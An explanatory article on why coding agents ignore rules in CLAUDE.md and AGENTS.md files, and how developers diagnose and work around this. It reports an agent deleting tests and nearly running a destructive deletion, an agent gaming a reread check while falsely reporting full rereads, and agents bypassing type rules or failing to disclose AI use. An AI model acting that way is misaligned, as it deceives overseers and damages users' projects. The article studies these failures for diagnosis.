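# When coding agents stop following instructions: how developers diagnose the cause and work around it

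## How a coding agent receives written instructions

A coding agent is software that carries out programming requests written in ordinary language by reading and editing a project's files and running commands on the developer's machine. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. Every session starts from an empty conversation, so developers put the rules they would otherwise retype into a text file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent receives at the start. These instruction files include build commands, coding conventions and prohibitions.

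A common case involves package managers, the programs that download the outside libraries a project depends on. JavaScript has several, including npm and pnpm, and a project normally uses only one. BeyondIT's *The Only CLAUDE.md Post Worth Reading Before You Write Another Rule* begins with a developer who had written "MANDATORY: Never use npm. This project uses pnpm." The developer restarted Claude Code and entered a first prompt in a clean session, and Claude Code ran `npm install`. The developer then made the rule more specific, explained why it mattered, and opened another clean session, but Claude Code ran `npm install` again.

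When a coding agent runs npm in a pnpm project, the result is mostly a nuisance. npm creates `package-lock.json`, its own record of exact library versions, and *Solving the Issue of Claude Code Running npm install in pnpm Projects* describes the resulting lockfile conflicts. Ignored instructions can also cause worse problems. In *Why your AI agent ignores the rules you wrote*, Arseni had a rule against using `pnpm add` for native packages in a mobile-app project, but the agent did so in the next session. pnpm installed version 0.79 of the React Native framework where the project required 0.76. The JavaScript still compiled, the native module failed only at runtime, and Arseni lost an hour. Pocock, in *How To Use Claude Code Hooks To Enforce The Right CLI*, reports that a plain "use pnpm" line works most of the time. None of these writers counted how often agents followed the rules. But a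 rule that usually works is harder to diagnose than one that never does, because the developer can't simply conclude that the instruction file is broken.

### From the file to the command

It helps to follow the pnpm rule through one session. The agent has two parts. The model is the language model that produces the text and decides which tools to call; it has no access to the disk. The harness is the software around it, which loads files, runs tools and manages the conversation. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor are all harnesses. (According to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 but kept its harness. Earlier studies and documentation use the old name.)

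When the developer starts a session, the harness looks for instruction files in fixed places and copies their text into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. The window then contains the pnpm rule, the harness maker's instructions (the system prompt) and the tool descriptions, and it soon also contains source files and command output. Claude Code adds the text of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that the model is not guaranteed to follow it strictly.

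The developer asks for a calendar widget. The model chooses a library and writes a tool call, which is structured text specifying a command for the harness to run. By default, nothing checks that command against the rule. The rule can only make `pnpm add` more likely and `npm install` less likely. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts, so changing that setting can change the command even if the file stays the same.

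The harness then runs the command, and at this step a developer can enforce a rule with a hook, which is a script that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, whatever the model outputs. A hook that runs before each command can block npm commands, for example. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, similarly describes instructions as advisory, while permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation hold regardless of what the model produces.

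When a long conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code then rereads the project's root CLAUDE.md from disk, so a pnpm rule written there is restored in full. A rule that the developer typed only into the chat is lost unless the summary includes it.

### Where a rule can fail

Six things can go wrong on this route, and any of them can end in the same `npm install`.

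1. The harness does not load the file. The file may have the wrong name or sit in a folder the harness doesn't search. There are smaller accidents too. *whyrule*, a checker for Claude Code's instruction files, flags a "use pnpm" line inside an HTML comment (Claude Code strips those before loading), imports of files that have since moved, and rules whose file pattern matches nothing in the project. To the developer the agent looks ignorant: it breaks the easy rules along with the hard ones, from the first prompt onward.

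2. Another file displaces or contradicts the rule. A developer's personal file may favour npm while the project's file requires pnpm, or one file may stop the harness from reading another. A typical sign is that the rule works for a colleague and fails on this machine. With a plain contradiction the agent may also switch sides between sessions, since the model may pick either instruction. The rival text need not be the developer's own: Claude Code adds its own guidance on commits and pull requests, which can compete with a project's rules on the same subject.

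3. Compaction drops the rule. The agent uses pnpm for an hour, the harness compacts the conversation, and the next install uses npm. The timing gives it away.

4. The rule is in the context window and the model does not apply it. The agent keeps to most of the file and breaks this line, perhaps on one occasion in several. Anthropic names three conditions that make this more likely: wording vague enough to read in several ways, two files that conflict, and a file so long that individual rules get less attention.

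5. The model applies the rule in a way its author did not intend. A sample file in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* contains both "Prefer `pnpm` when installing dependencies" and an instruction to run `npm test` after every JavaScript change. An agent that tries pnpm, hits an error and falls back to npm has arguably broken nothing in that file. The developer sees an action that fits the letter of the rule and defeats its purpose. Arseni puts the React Native failure down to wording as well: the rule named a forbidden command and offered nothing in its place.

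6. The model or the harness has changed. A setup that worked for months stops working although nobody has edited the file, and other people may complain in the same week. Harnesses change fast enough to make this a live possibility at any time. Soldani checked one edition of the handbook against Claude Code 2.1.241 on 23 August 2026 and the next against 2.1.322 on 12 November, which is 81 version numbers in 81 days.

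BeyondIT's case could be any of the first five. The developer had restarted in a clean session, which makes compaction unlikely, but the post doesn't mention any check that the file had loaded.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes. A language model labelled the causes, attributing 73.68% of those violations to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction and 4.91% to a default habit of the agent that overrode the constraint. Across all the episodes, it attributed 15.36% to underspecified instructions and 4.30% to loss of earlier context.

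These figures are uncertain because "failure to follow" was the label for cases where nothing more specific fitted, and the labelling model matched the experts' agreed answer on causes only 72% of the time (two human annotators matched each other 65% of the time). Still, Tang and colleagues compared the agent's behaviour with what developers had typed in the session. A constraint typed into the chat is in the model's context at least until compaction, so a missing file can't be the whole explanation for broken rules.

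### What each harness loads

Loading is the part of the route that vendors document exactly, and it differs between harnesses more than one might expect.

Claude Code gathers rules from several scopes, broadest first: a file that an organisation's administrators install, the user's own `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, the project's CLAUDE.md, and a private CLAUDE.local.md that stays out of version control. It looks for the last two in the folder where the developer launched it and in every folder above. A session in `foo/bar/` loads `foo/CLAUDE.md` and then `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`, with any CLAUDE.local.md directly after the CLAUDE.md from the same folder. Claude Code joins all these files into one text, and no file overrides another. Anthropic warns that if a user-level rule and a project-level rule conflict, Claude may follow either.

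Claude Code loads an instruction file in a subdirectory, such as `packages/web/CLAUDE.md`, only after the model reads, writes or edits another file in that folder. If the pnpm rule is in that file and the model runs an install command from the project root before opening anything in `packages/web`, the rule is not yet in the context window. Rules tied to a file pattern behave much the same way. After compaction, both kinds are absent again until the model next touches a matching file.

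Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because, it says, longer files reduce adherence. Claude Code loads the whole file at launch unless it exceeds 4 MiB, in which case it loads none of it. Since version 2.1.309, files that load on demand have had a lower limit, which is 40,000 characters for a context window of 200,000 tokens and higher for larger windows. If a file exceeds that limit, the model receives the start of the file and an instruction to read the rest.

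Older advice is most likely to be wrong about AGENTS.md. Claude Code did not read the file directly until version 2.1.277, which *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) dates to 18 September 2026. Some sessions, such as those running through Amazon Bedrock or with telemetry off, did not read it until 2.1.281. The published description of *whyrule* still lists AGENTS.md as a file Claude Code does not read, which was correct before September.

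Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md by default, but only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it. If a developer joins a project whose only instruction file is AGENTS.md, Claude Code loads it and prints a line confirming this. If the developer then creates a CLAUDE.local.md containing only a private preference, such as a request for shorter answers, Claude Code reads that file from the next session and skips AGENTS.md. It stops loading the pnpm rule and the project's other instructions for this developer only. Colleagues notice nothing, and the repository's history contains no change that would explain the problem. Setting the "Project instructions" option to `claude-md-and-agents-md` makes Claude Code read both files. Putting the preference in `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` instead also avoids the problem.

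The table puts these rules beside those that OpenAI documents for Codex CLI and those in Cursor's *Rules*.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Cursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal rules | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`; `CLAUDE.local.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` | User Rules, in the settings |
| Project rules | `CLAUDE.md`; `AGENTS.md` under the condition above | `AGENTS.md`, at most one file per folder | `.mdc` files in `.cursor/rules`; `AGENTS.md` |
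| Subdirectory files | Load when the model works on a file there | Load only if the session starts in or below that folder | Apply when the agent works on files there |
| Conflicting rules | The model may follow either | The file nearest the working folder comes last and should win | Team rules, then Project, then User |
| Size | 4 MiB per file at launch | 32 KiB for all project files together | No stated cap; Cursor advises under 500 lines |

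Codex CLI builds its chain of instruction files once per run, so mid-session edits have no effect until a restart. In any folder, AGENTS.override.md entirely replaces AGENTS.md; Claude Code doesn't read the override file. Codex CLI also stops adding text once it reaches the size limit and, according to *Bootstrapping AGENTS.md* (2026), gives no warning. Because it works from the project root downwards, it drops the rules nearest the developer's own work, which are usually the most specific.

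Depending on its type, a Cursor rule applies always, when a matching file is in context, when the agent judges from a description that it is relevant, or only when the developer mentions it by name. A description-based pnpm rule may therefore never reach the model if the agent doesn't judge it relevant. Cursor ignores plain `.md` files in `.cursor/rules`. According to Cursor's help article, also titled *Rules*, Cursor applies CLAUDE.md to every conversation, but none of these rules affect tab completion, inline editing or the pull-request reviewer. Tab completion can therefore suggest npm without the agent having ignored a pnpm rule.

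### How common the files are, and what they contain

On 16 October 2026, Zarzycki checked the 22,854 repositories that GitHub's search returned in thirteen programming languages, all with at least 1,000 stars and some activity in the previous 90 days. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the root folder. The share was 59.6% among the 89 most-starred projects, and by language it ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

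Given the loading rules, it matters whether a project has CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or both. In 2,566 repositories, there was only AGENTS.md. Until September, Claude Code users in these repositories got no project rules from that file without a workaround, and these are the repositories where a private CLAUDE.local.md causes problems today. Another 2,388 repositories had both files. In 1,540 of those, CLAUDE.md directs Claude Code to AGENTS.md through a link, an import or a pointer. A link or import works, but a sentence asking the model to read AGENTS.md works only if the model opens the file. In 598 repositories, the two files have separate content, so by default Claude Code and Codex CLI start the same job with different rules unless one file imports the other.

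The median set of instructions is 818 words long, and nine in ten are under about 3,000, so at typical word lengths few root files should reach even Codex CLI's limit on their own. Nearly all sets (98.2%) contain at least one rule. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements are rules, and the rest are descriptions and references such as commands. Rules most often cover code conventions (74.4% of repositories) and building and delivery (72.6%). The most common specific rule, found in 49.7% of repositories, is that the agent must verify its work before declaring it done. This rule is harder to check than a ban on npm because breaking it doesn't leave a command that shows the violation.

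Developers prohibit something in 77.8% of repositories and mark at least one rule as mandatory in 80.9%, but they give no reason for 74.0% of directives. Zarzycki leaves open whether reasons or emphasis change what agents do. Only 3.5% of directives are vague, fewer than the standard advice about wording might suggest.

Santos, Costa and colleagues (2025) got different results from an older sample in *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents*. They sorted the section headings of 328 CLAUDE.md files from August 2025 and found software architecture in 72.6% of the files and testing in 35.4%. The difference shouldn't be read as a trend, because they counted headings rather than individual statements. One of their examples, from the Python project Marvin, is a package-manager rule of the kind that fails in the stories above: "Use `uv` for dependency management and script execution".

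Claude models read and labelled the statements behind Zarzycki's content figures. When Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand, the models' labels matched the hand coding 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43–50% of the time on its subject area. The 98.2% figure is therefore fairly reliable, and the 49.7% figure much less so. The census covers only root files and counts what projects have written. It doesn't show what a given agent had in its context window on a given day, which a developer has to check on the machine where the rule failed.

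## Checking whether the instructions were read

"It ignored my rules" is too vague to check. Aident AI's *Claude Code Not Following CLAUDE.md?* recommends cutting the complaint down to a single rule, with the behaviour the developer expected, the behaviour they saw, and a file or command that proves the difference. For the package-manager rule, that might be:

- Expected: the agent uses pnpm for dependency changes.
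- Observed: the agent ran `npm install`.
- Proof: a new `package-lock.json`, which appears in the output of `git status --short`.

Wording a rule carefully prevents some disputes about whether the agent broke it. An agent that runs `npm test` hasn't broken this rule, because running tests doesn't change a dependency. The proof also depends on what was in the folder beforehand, since a colleague or a script can create a lockfile too. Aident AI therefore starts from a clean or saved working copy. The developer then opens a fresh session in the folder where the failure happened.

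The developer next checks whether the rule reached the model's context window, which is all "reading" means here. They can inspect what the harness loaded, or add a harmless instruction and see whether the agent follows it.

### Inspecting what loaded

In Claude Code, the first command to run is `/context`, which breaks down everything in the context window and lists instruction files under "Memory files". According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude can't see a CLAUDE.md that is missing from this list. Anthropic's *Debug your configuration* makes an exception for subdirectory files such as `packages/web/CLAUDE.md`, which load on demand, so it is normal for them to be missing. To check these files, the developer can set up a hook on the `InstructionsLoaded` event that logs each instruction file that loads, with the time and the reason.

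Claude Code's other inspection commands answer narrower questions.

| Command | What it shows | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/context` | Instruction files loaded at the start, and what else fills the window | In fullscreen mode, only `/context all` lists individual items |
| `/memory` | Places where instruction files can be | Includes files that do not exist yet |
| `/hooks` | Hooks registered for this session | A registered hook may still never run |
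| `/doctor` | Invalid settings files, unused extensions, and text in CLAUDE.md that the model could work out from the code | Checks the setup, not what the agent did |
| `/status` | Which settings sources are active | Covers settings, not instruction files |

`/memory` is the easiest of these to misread. It lists the project's CLAUDE.md whether or not the file exists, so the entry doesn't show that the file was loaded. `/hooks` is useful when a developer has a hook that blocks npm but `npm install` still runs. If the hook is listed, the problem is usually its matcher, the field that specifies which tools the hook applies to. For example, a matcher of `bash` never matches because the tool's name is `Bash` and matching is case-sensitive.

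A file can appear in the list without having reached the part of the agent that broke the rule. Claude Code delegates some work to subagents, separate agents that the main one starts for a particular job. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents don't load CLAUDE.md, so a plan could include `npm install` even though `/context` lists the file for the main conversation. Anthropic advises restating the instruction when delegating to either one. Subagents that developers define do load CLAUDE.md, unless the definition contains the `omitClaudeMd` setting.

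`claude --safe-mode` starts a session without CLAUDE.md, hooks and most other customisations. Anthropic offers it for checking whether one of these is causing a problem. It also shows what the agent does without the instructions. If the agent picks pnpm in safe mode, perhaps because it noticed the project's existing lockfile, then using pnpm in an ordinary session is no evidence that the pnpm rule loaded.

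Codex CLI has a more direct check, `codex debug prompt-input`, which prints the exact input the model would receive. OpenAI labels the command experimental. In Simplified Guide's example for a payments folder, the output contains the text of the root AGENTS.md followed by the text of the folder's override file. The guide notes that Codex produces this output locally, before sending anything to a model. Searching the output for the pnpm line is better than checking a list of file names, because the output would omit a line beyond Codex's size limit. `codex doctor` covers installation and configuration, and developers can check `~/.codex/log/codex-tui.log` afterwards to see which instruction files a session loaded.

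OpenAI also suggests asking Codex to summarise its current instructions. The summary is a self-report, though the developer can compare it with the file. But an agent can open AGENTS.md to answer, so the developer should check that it gave the summary without reading anything first.

If the file did load, Anthropic concludes that the issue is "likely how the instruction is written". It gives no figures for this, and there is reason for doubt, since most of the violations that Tang and colleagues studied appeared to involve an instruction that the agent had clearly received. Finding the file in `/context` rules out only a missing file, and only for the main conversation.

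### Planting a marker

A marker test needs no inspection command, so it works in any harness that loads an instruction file. The developer adds a harmless, conspicuous instruction to the file and looks for its effect in the replies. Many developers call this marker a canary. One from November 2025 was "always speak like a pirate". In December 2025, another developer told Claude to address him as "Mr Tinkleberry". When Claude stopped using the name consistently, he concluded that it was ignoring CLAUDE.md.

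*Context Markers* describes a version for projects with several rule files. Each reply starts with a four-leaf clover if the agent has the general rules, followed by other emojis for any other files or roles in use, such as a tick for the role of committing code. A developer who adds an important instruction halfway through a conversation can give it a new emoji too. Separate symbols are useful because a marker is evidence only that the agent has the text the marker came with, so a clover from the developer's personal file doesn't show that the project's file loaded.

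A good marker is something the agent would never do unprompted. No agent calls a developer Mr Tinkleberry by chance, so when the name appears, the instruction must have reached the model somehow. It need not have come from CLAUDE.md. Claude Code has an "auto memory", a set of notes that the model writes from the developer's corrections and preferences, and the start of its index loads in every session. If the developer complains in the chat that the name is missing, the name could end up in those notes and reappear the next day whether or not CLAUDE.md loads. Using a new marker for each test avoids this. (A marker inside an HTML comment won't work, because Claude Code strips those.)

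When the name doesn't appear, either the file failed to load or the model received the instruction and didn't follow it. A secret string removes most of this ambiguity because the model only has to repeat it, not maintain a habit. AceHack (2026), in *test(.claude/rules): canary for harness-native auto-load empirical test*, set up such a test on 1 May to check whether Claude Code automatically loads files in `.claude/rules/`, as Anthropic documents. If it didn't, the project would need its own tool for finding rules.

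In a pull request (a proposed code change), AceHack put the string `RULES_AUTOLOAD_CANARY_2026_05_01_LIVE_OFF_THE_LAND` in a rules file. The test is to restart Claude Code and ask for the string without naming the file. If the agent can answer from its context window, loading works. If it has to open the file first, the test has failed, even though the answer is correct. The pull request includes no result.

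The set-up is flawed because AceHack also wrote the string into the commit message, where an agent looking through the project's history could find it without the rules file. The developer therefore has to check that the agent made no tool call before answering, and would do better to keep the string only in the file under test. AceHack suggested `/memory` as another check, but `/context` is the better choice given what Anthropic now documents about `/memory`.

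### When a marker disappears mid-session

A developer runs the secret-string test once, in a fresh session, and gets close to a yes-or-no answer about whether the instructions loaded. An instruction to start every reply with a name usually stays in place for weeks, and developers use it to judge whether a long session is still reliable. This use depends on a much stronger claim. AgentsRoom's *The Canary Trick* claims that as the context window fills up, the model drops its smallest instruction first, and "a turn or two" later begins to invent files and programming interfaces. It advises developers who notice the name is missing to distrust the last couple of replies and start again in a clean session.

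AgentsRoom makes a program for supervising several agents, with a warning of this kind built in, and offers no data for the claim. The proposed mechanism isn't obviously right either. After thirty replies that begin with "Felix", the context window holds thirty examples of the pattern, and a model could go on copying them without drawing on the instruction file at all. In that case the marker would outlast harder rules. To settle the matter, someone would have to record many long sessions, note when the marker first went missing, and have people who couldn't see the marker judge when the work went wrong. (An experiment with 1,650 sessions does count a marker, but one that the agent has to put in its code.)

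Even if misses are more common in bad sessions, a single miss is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 10% of sessions are degraded, that the marker goes missing in 60% of those, and that it also goes missing in 5% of sound sessions. All three numbers are assumptions, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Out of 1,000 sessions:

- 100 are degraded, and 60 of these have a miss.
- 900 are sound, and 45 of these have a miss.

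That makes 105 sessions with a miss, of which 60, or 57%, are degraded. A developer who restarts after every miss will therefore discard a sound session more than four times in ten. This may be acceptable because restarting takes little effort, but 57% is weak evidence for announcing that the model has got worse. Of the 895 sessions without a miss, 40 are degraded, so seeing the marker throughout a session lowers the estimated chance that it is degraded from 10% to about 4.5%.

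The result depends heavily on the 5%. If 1% of sound sessions had a miss, a miss would mean degradation 87% of the time; if 20% did, it would mean degradation only 25% of the time. A miss is a less reliable sign of degradation in long sessions, because every reply is another chance for a slip. If a sound session has a 1% chance of a miss at each reply, and misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 replies is 39%. A miss would then mean degradation only about 14% of the time. AgentsRoom's own program, which uses a status line as its marker, waits for two misses in a row. On the same assumptions, this reduces the chance of a false alarm in a sound session of 50 replies to about 0.5%, but it will also overlook some sessions that have degraded.

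Developers have compared the marker to the clause in Van Halen's concert contracts that banned brown M&Ms. The clause worked as a test because a promoter who had missed it had probably skimmed the rest of the contract too. A coding agent, however, can keep using the marker while breaking more serious rules. The instruction to use a name is easy to follow, applies to every reply and conflicts with nothing else in the context window. The pnpm rule applies perhaps once a day, when the agent writes a tool call, and may conflict with a README full of npm commands. SkillsIndex recommends markers but acknowledges that some models keep using them while getting worse at harder instructions, and it suggests spot-checking the real work as well.

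### Rules the agent has to find for itself

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) provides better evidence that agents can fail to follow a rule that has been loaded. Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. Some ban such contributions, while others require contributors to disclose the AI's involvement, run certain checks, or leave certain steps to a human. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 106 issues from 49 of these projects and asked four coding agents to fix each issue and prepare a pull request. In the first condition, nobody mentioned the rules to the agents.

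The agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. They broke the rule in 248 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file.

This count covers files such as CONTRIBUTING.md, which projects write for human contributors and the harness doesn't load automatically. Such a file enters the model's context only if the model opens it, and a request to fix a bug gives it little reason to. Yang and colleagues excluded cases where the rule was already in a file that the harness loads automatically, such as AGENTS.md, so the count doesn't mean that agents leave CLAUDE.md unread.

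By subtraction, the agent neither opened the file nor broke the rule in another 93 runs. Some agents do what a rule asks even without reading it. Without prompting, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the agents' defaults. Running the tests would therefore be useless as a sign that GPT-5.5 had read the instructions.

Yang and colleagues then verified what each harness loads and copied the exact rule into an AGENTS.md file that every harness would load. A missing file therefore can't explain any remaining failures. The table shows compliance rates before and after this change.

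| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing AI use, unprompted | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclosing AI use, rule loaded | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Running checks, unprompted | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Running checks, rule loaded | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Refusing banned work, unprompted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
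| Refusing banned work, rule loaded | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the disclosure rule in 77% of runs and the ban in none, although both rules reached it by the same route. A developer who had used disclosure as the marker would have been badly misled about the ban. Loading also made almost no difference to whether agents ran the checks. (The paper's abstract credits reminders and quoted rules with improving this, but its own results show an improvement only after feedback.)

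The feedback was a single message, sent after a violation, that named the clause and asked the agent to fix its submission. After receiving it, agents carried out the checks in 90–100% of the failed runs and made a truthful disclosure in 55–97%. For the ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, withdrawing its contribution in 7 of 30 runs, while GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30.

Most of these percentages come from 25 to 30 runs each, so differences of one or two runs are not meaningful, and 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. The gap between 77% and 0% is still too large to be due to chance. The ban is an unusually hard case, because the agent can obey it only by refusing what the user has just asked for.

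Developers commonly point agents to rules kept elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that contributions must comply with the repository's AI policy, without quoting the policy. Disclosure rose from 17% to 31% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 40% to 60% for GPT-5.5, but stayed at 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell to 14% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Quoting the rule led to clearly higher disclosure for three of the four agents.

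*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) separates the difficulty of finding a policy from the difficulty of following it by using two settings for its 500 tasks. In one, the agent is given the address of the project's policy documents and told to consult them before starting. In the other, it is told to read a single local file that contains all the policy statements. If compliance were higher with the local file, the difference would measure how much having to search for the policies reduces compliance. Neither setting would reproduce the 3.5% figure, because both direct the agent to the rules.

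### Pages that arrive incomplete

An agent that opens a document may receive only part of it, especially if the document is a web page. Carey released the Agent Reading Test in April 2026 to detect this. The agent completes ten tasks by reading web pages that contain planted marker strings, answering questions, and reporting the strings it found. A form compares those strings with the known set for 16 of the 20 points, and a person judges the other four. The pattern of missing strings helps locate the fault, such as a page being cut off after about 40,000 characters or content behind a tab being missed.

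*Designing an agent reading test* (Carey, 2026) describes a test on which no current agent is expected to get full marks, with tasks calibrated so that each kind of loss affects at least some agents in practice. It gives the designer's account of what the test catches, but no table of scores. Other work on the same tools supports this account. *Methodology* reports that when Carey examined web fetching in Claude Code, a second, smaller model summarised each page before the main model saw it. *Platform Comparisons* reports that another coding tool, Windsurf Cascade, got only about 20–35% of the expected text, with little or no prose, from pages whose content is built in the browser. *Agent Ecosystem Testing* found, in tests of the same tool, that agents could claim to have read content they struggled to reproduce.

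Carey also noticed that agents put in more effort when they recognise a test, retrying failed requests, looking for fallbacks and scanning more carefully. A developer checking whether an agent has read something should therefore make the question look like ordinary work.

These losses don't affect a CLAUDE.md file that the harness copies in from disk, but they matter when the file contains only a link to the company's style guide. A developer can use Carey's method by placing one string near the top of the guide and another near the bottom, then asking the agent for both after a routine task. If the agent returns both, it received at least those two parts of the guide. A missing string is harder to interpret, because a summarising model may discard a meaningless string but keep the rule beside it.

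## Asking an assistant why the rules were broken

If the instruction file loaded and the agent still broke a rule, the easiest way to find out why seems to be to ask a model. Some developers ask the agent that broke the rule, in the same conversation. Others describe the problem to a fresh session of the same model, or give the files and the transcript to a different model. Any of these will usually produce a confident, readable explanation, but it is harder to establish whether the explanation is true.

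### The deleted tests

In *That time it tried to delete all my tests*, Jesse Vincent describes a problem with Claude that got worse over three days. On the first day, Claude removed one assertion (a single check inside a test), and on the second it deleted a whole test file from a project in active use. On the third, Vincent stopped it just before it ran `rm -rf **/*test*`, which deletes files and folders with "test" in their names.

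Vincent pasted the same prompt into five parallel Claude Code sessions. It said roughly that Claude had been deleting tests and that this was getting worse, and it asked why Claude thought it was doing this. One session gave an answer that Vincent remembers only as nutty. The other four gave nearly identical answers about two statements in CLAUDE.md. One statement made Claude responsible for all tests, and the other compared even a single failing test to the failure of the project. The four sessions suggested that Claude was getting anxious about failing tests, and that tests can't fail if there aren't any.

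Vincent thought that blocking edits to test files would do more harm than good, and had found that models follow "don't" and "never" rules badly. Vincent instead added one sentence to the file: "The only thing worse than a failing test is a reduction in test coverage." Vincent reports no deletions since.

The agreement among four of the five answers is weak corroboration, because the sessions were hardly independent. They shared a model, an instruction file and a leading question, and none of them had deleted anything. Each had the two statements in its context window along with a complaint about tests, and most programmers could connect the statements to the complaint. The agreement shows that Claude tends to give this answer to this prompt. A useful control would have been a sixth session accused of something Claude had never done, such as deleting the documentation. If it had explained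 that just as fluently from the same file, the other four answers would be much weaker evidence. Nobody can check the original answers now, because Vincent no longer has the session logs and paraphrases from memory.

The deletions stopped after the edit, which is better evidence than the explanation itself, because three incidents in three days followed by none is hard to put down to luck. But the edit also added a line against losing tests, which would discourage deletion whatever was causing it. Perhaps training had left the model with a habit of getting test suites to pass by any available route, and the two statements had little to do with it. Removing them without adding the new line would have tested the explanation more directly. Vincent also didn't keep a copy of the project running with the old file, so a model update or a change in the work could have ended the deletions. The four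 sessions' answer is a plausible guess that led to a useful edit in one case.

### What each session can know

| Who answers | What it has | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent that broke the rule | The conversation, with its tool calls and results, until compaction | Any record of how the model reached the decision, beyond the text it produced at the time |
| A fresh session of the same model | The current files and instructions, and the same trained habits | The conversation, unless the developer supplies the session log |
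| A different model | Whatever files and logs the developer supplies | The first model's habits, and anything missing from the log |

Developers can ask an agent why it broke a rule, but they can verify only part of its answer. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a hook that intermittently ordered Claude to reread a file of coding rules. Claude called the Read tool on the correct file, but with a parameter that cut the reading short. Successive rereads covered 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, and each time Claude reported having reread the file. When the developer asked for an explanation, Claude answered: "I optimized against the check, not against the thing the check exists to verify." That sounds perceptive, but nobody can verify it. Claude also identified the first lapse, which came when the hook happened to fire twice in a row and Claude had just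 read the whole file. A developer can confirm that part from the session log, which includes the tool calls and their parameters. The developer guessed at the motive, which was that Claude saw no need to read the file again.

Compaction takes away much of this advantage. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compared ways of compacting a coding agent's conversation after the agent had settled on a plan. When it reached the relevant code, the agent still had the plan in 48–70% of runs with three methods that kept its prose word for word, 33% with a digest, and 23% with the default summary of Pi, the coding agent tested. In one example, the agent could see that it had read a file but not what it had concluded from it. So a developer who wants the erring agent's account should ask before the harness compacts the session.

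That agent may also defend itself. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to stick to an answer they could see was their own. When the answer was attributed to another model, the effect disappeared, and models changed their minds 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Criticism, however, made models underconfident. An accusing question could therefore prompt either a defence or an apology, neither of which would explain why the agent broke the rules.

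A fresh session has no memory of what an earlier session did. When Vincent's sessions wrote "I", they were describing what other sessions had done, and they relied on Vincent's account of it. They could have read the project's history to see which tests had been removed, but so could anyone else. A fresh session does share the trained habits of the agent that broke the rules, and the developer can observe those habits by giving it the same job and watching what it does, rather than questioning it.

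A different model has no earlier answer of its own to defend, but it depends entirely on what the developer hands over. If the log leaves out the system prompt, for instance, the model can't find a conflict with it. (Having Claude analyse thousands of session logs, as happened during the Claude Code complaints of early 2026, is mostly a way of counting what agents did, and raises different problems.)

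### Why a fluent admission may not contain the cause

*Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* describes a project with three rules about types, which tell a programming language what kind of data to expect. The rules required TypeScript, banned its catch-all type `any`, and preferred fixed types to guessing while the program runs. When Claude Opus 4.6 hit a type error between three service files, the right fix was to update the type in each file, which would have taken about a minute. Claude instead inserted a cast, which forces a value to pass as another type, where the error appeared. When asked why, it quoted all three rules verbatim, admitted "direct violation of instructions" and said it had no basis for bypassing them. The developer concluded that Claude knew the rules and chose not to follow them.

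The quotation is evidence that the rules were available to Claude when the developer asked. If nothing had changed in the session since the cast, they were probably available then too, which makes a missing file unlikely. But the admission only restated the complaint without giving a cause, so the developer had nothing to change in the file, whereas Vincent had at least got two statements to suspect from the four sessions. The developer went back to Opus 4.5 but doesn't mention giving either model the same type error again, so it isn't clear that the older one would have done better. An agent that describes a rule accurately may also still break it, since agents sometimes report a conflict and then ignore it.

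A model can produce an admission like this without any access to the reason for its action. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from the tokens already in its context window. A question adds tokens, and the model computes its answer from the longer text. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the problem with a guessing game:

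1. The user tells the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE".
2. After several turns, the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers, say, 7.
3. The experimenter repeats the game with the randomness in token selection switched off until the final answer, so that every run is identical up to that point.
4. With randomness switched on for the final answer, different runs can give different numbers.

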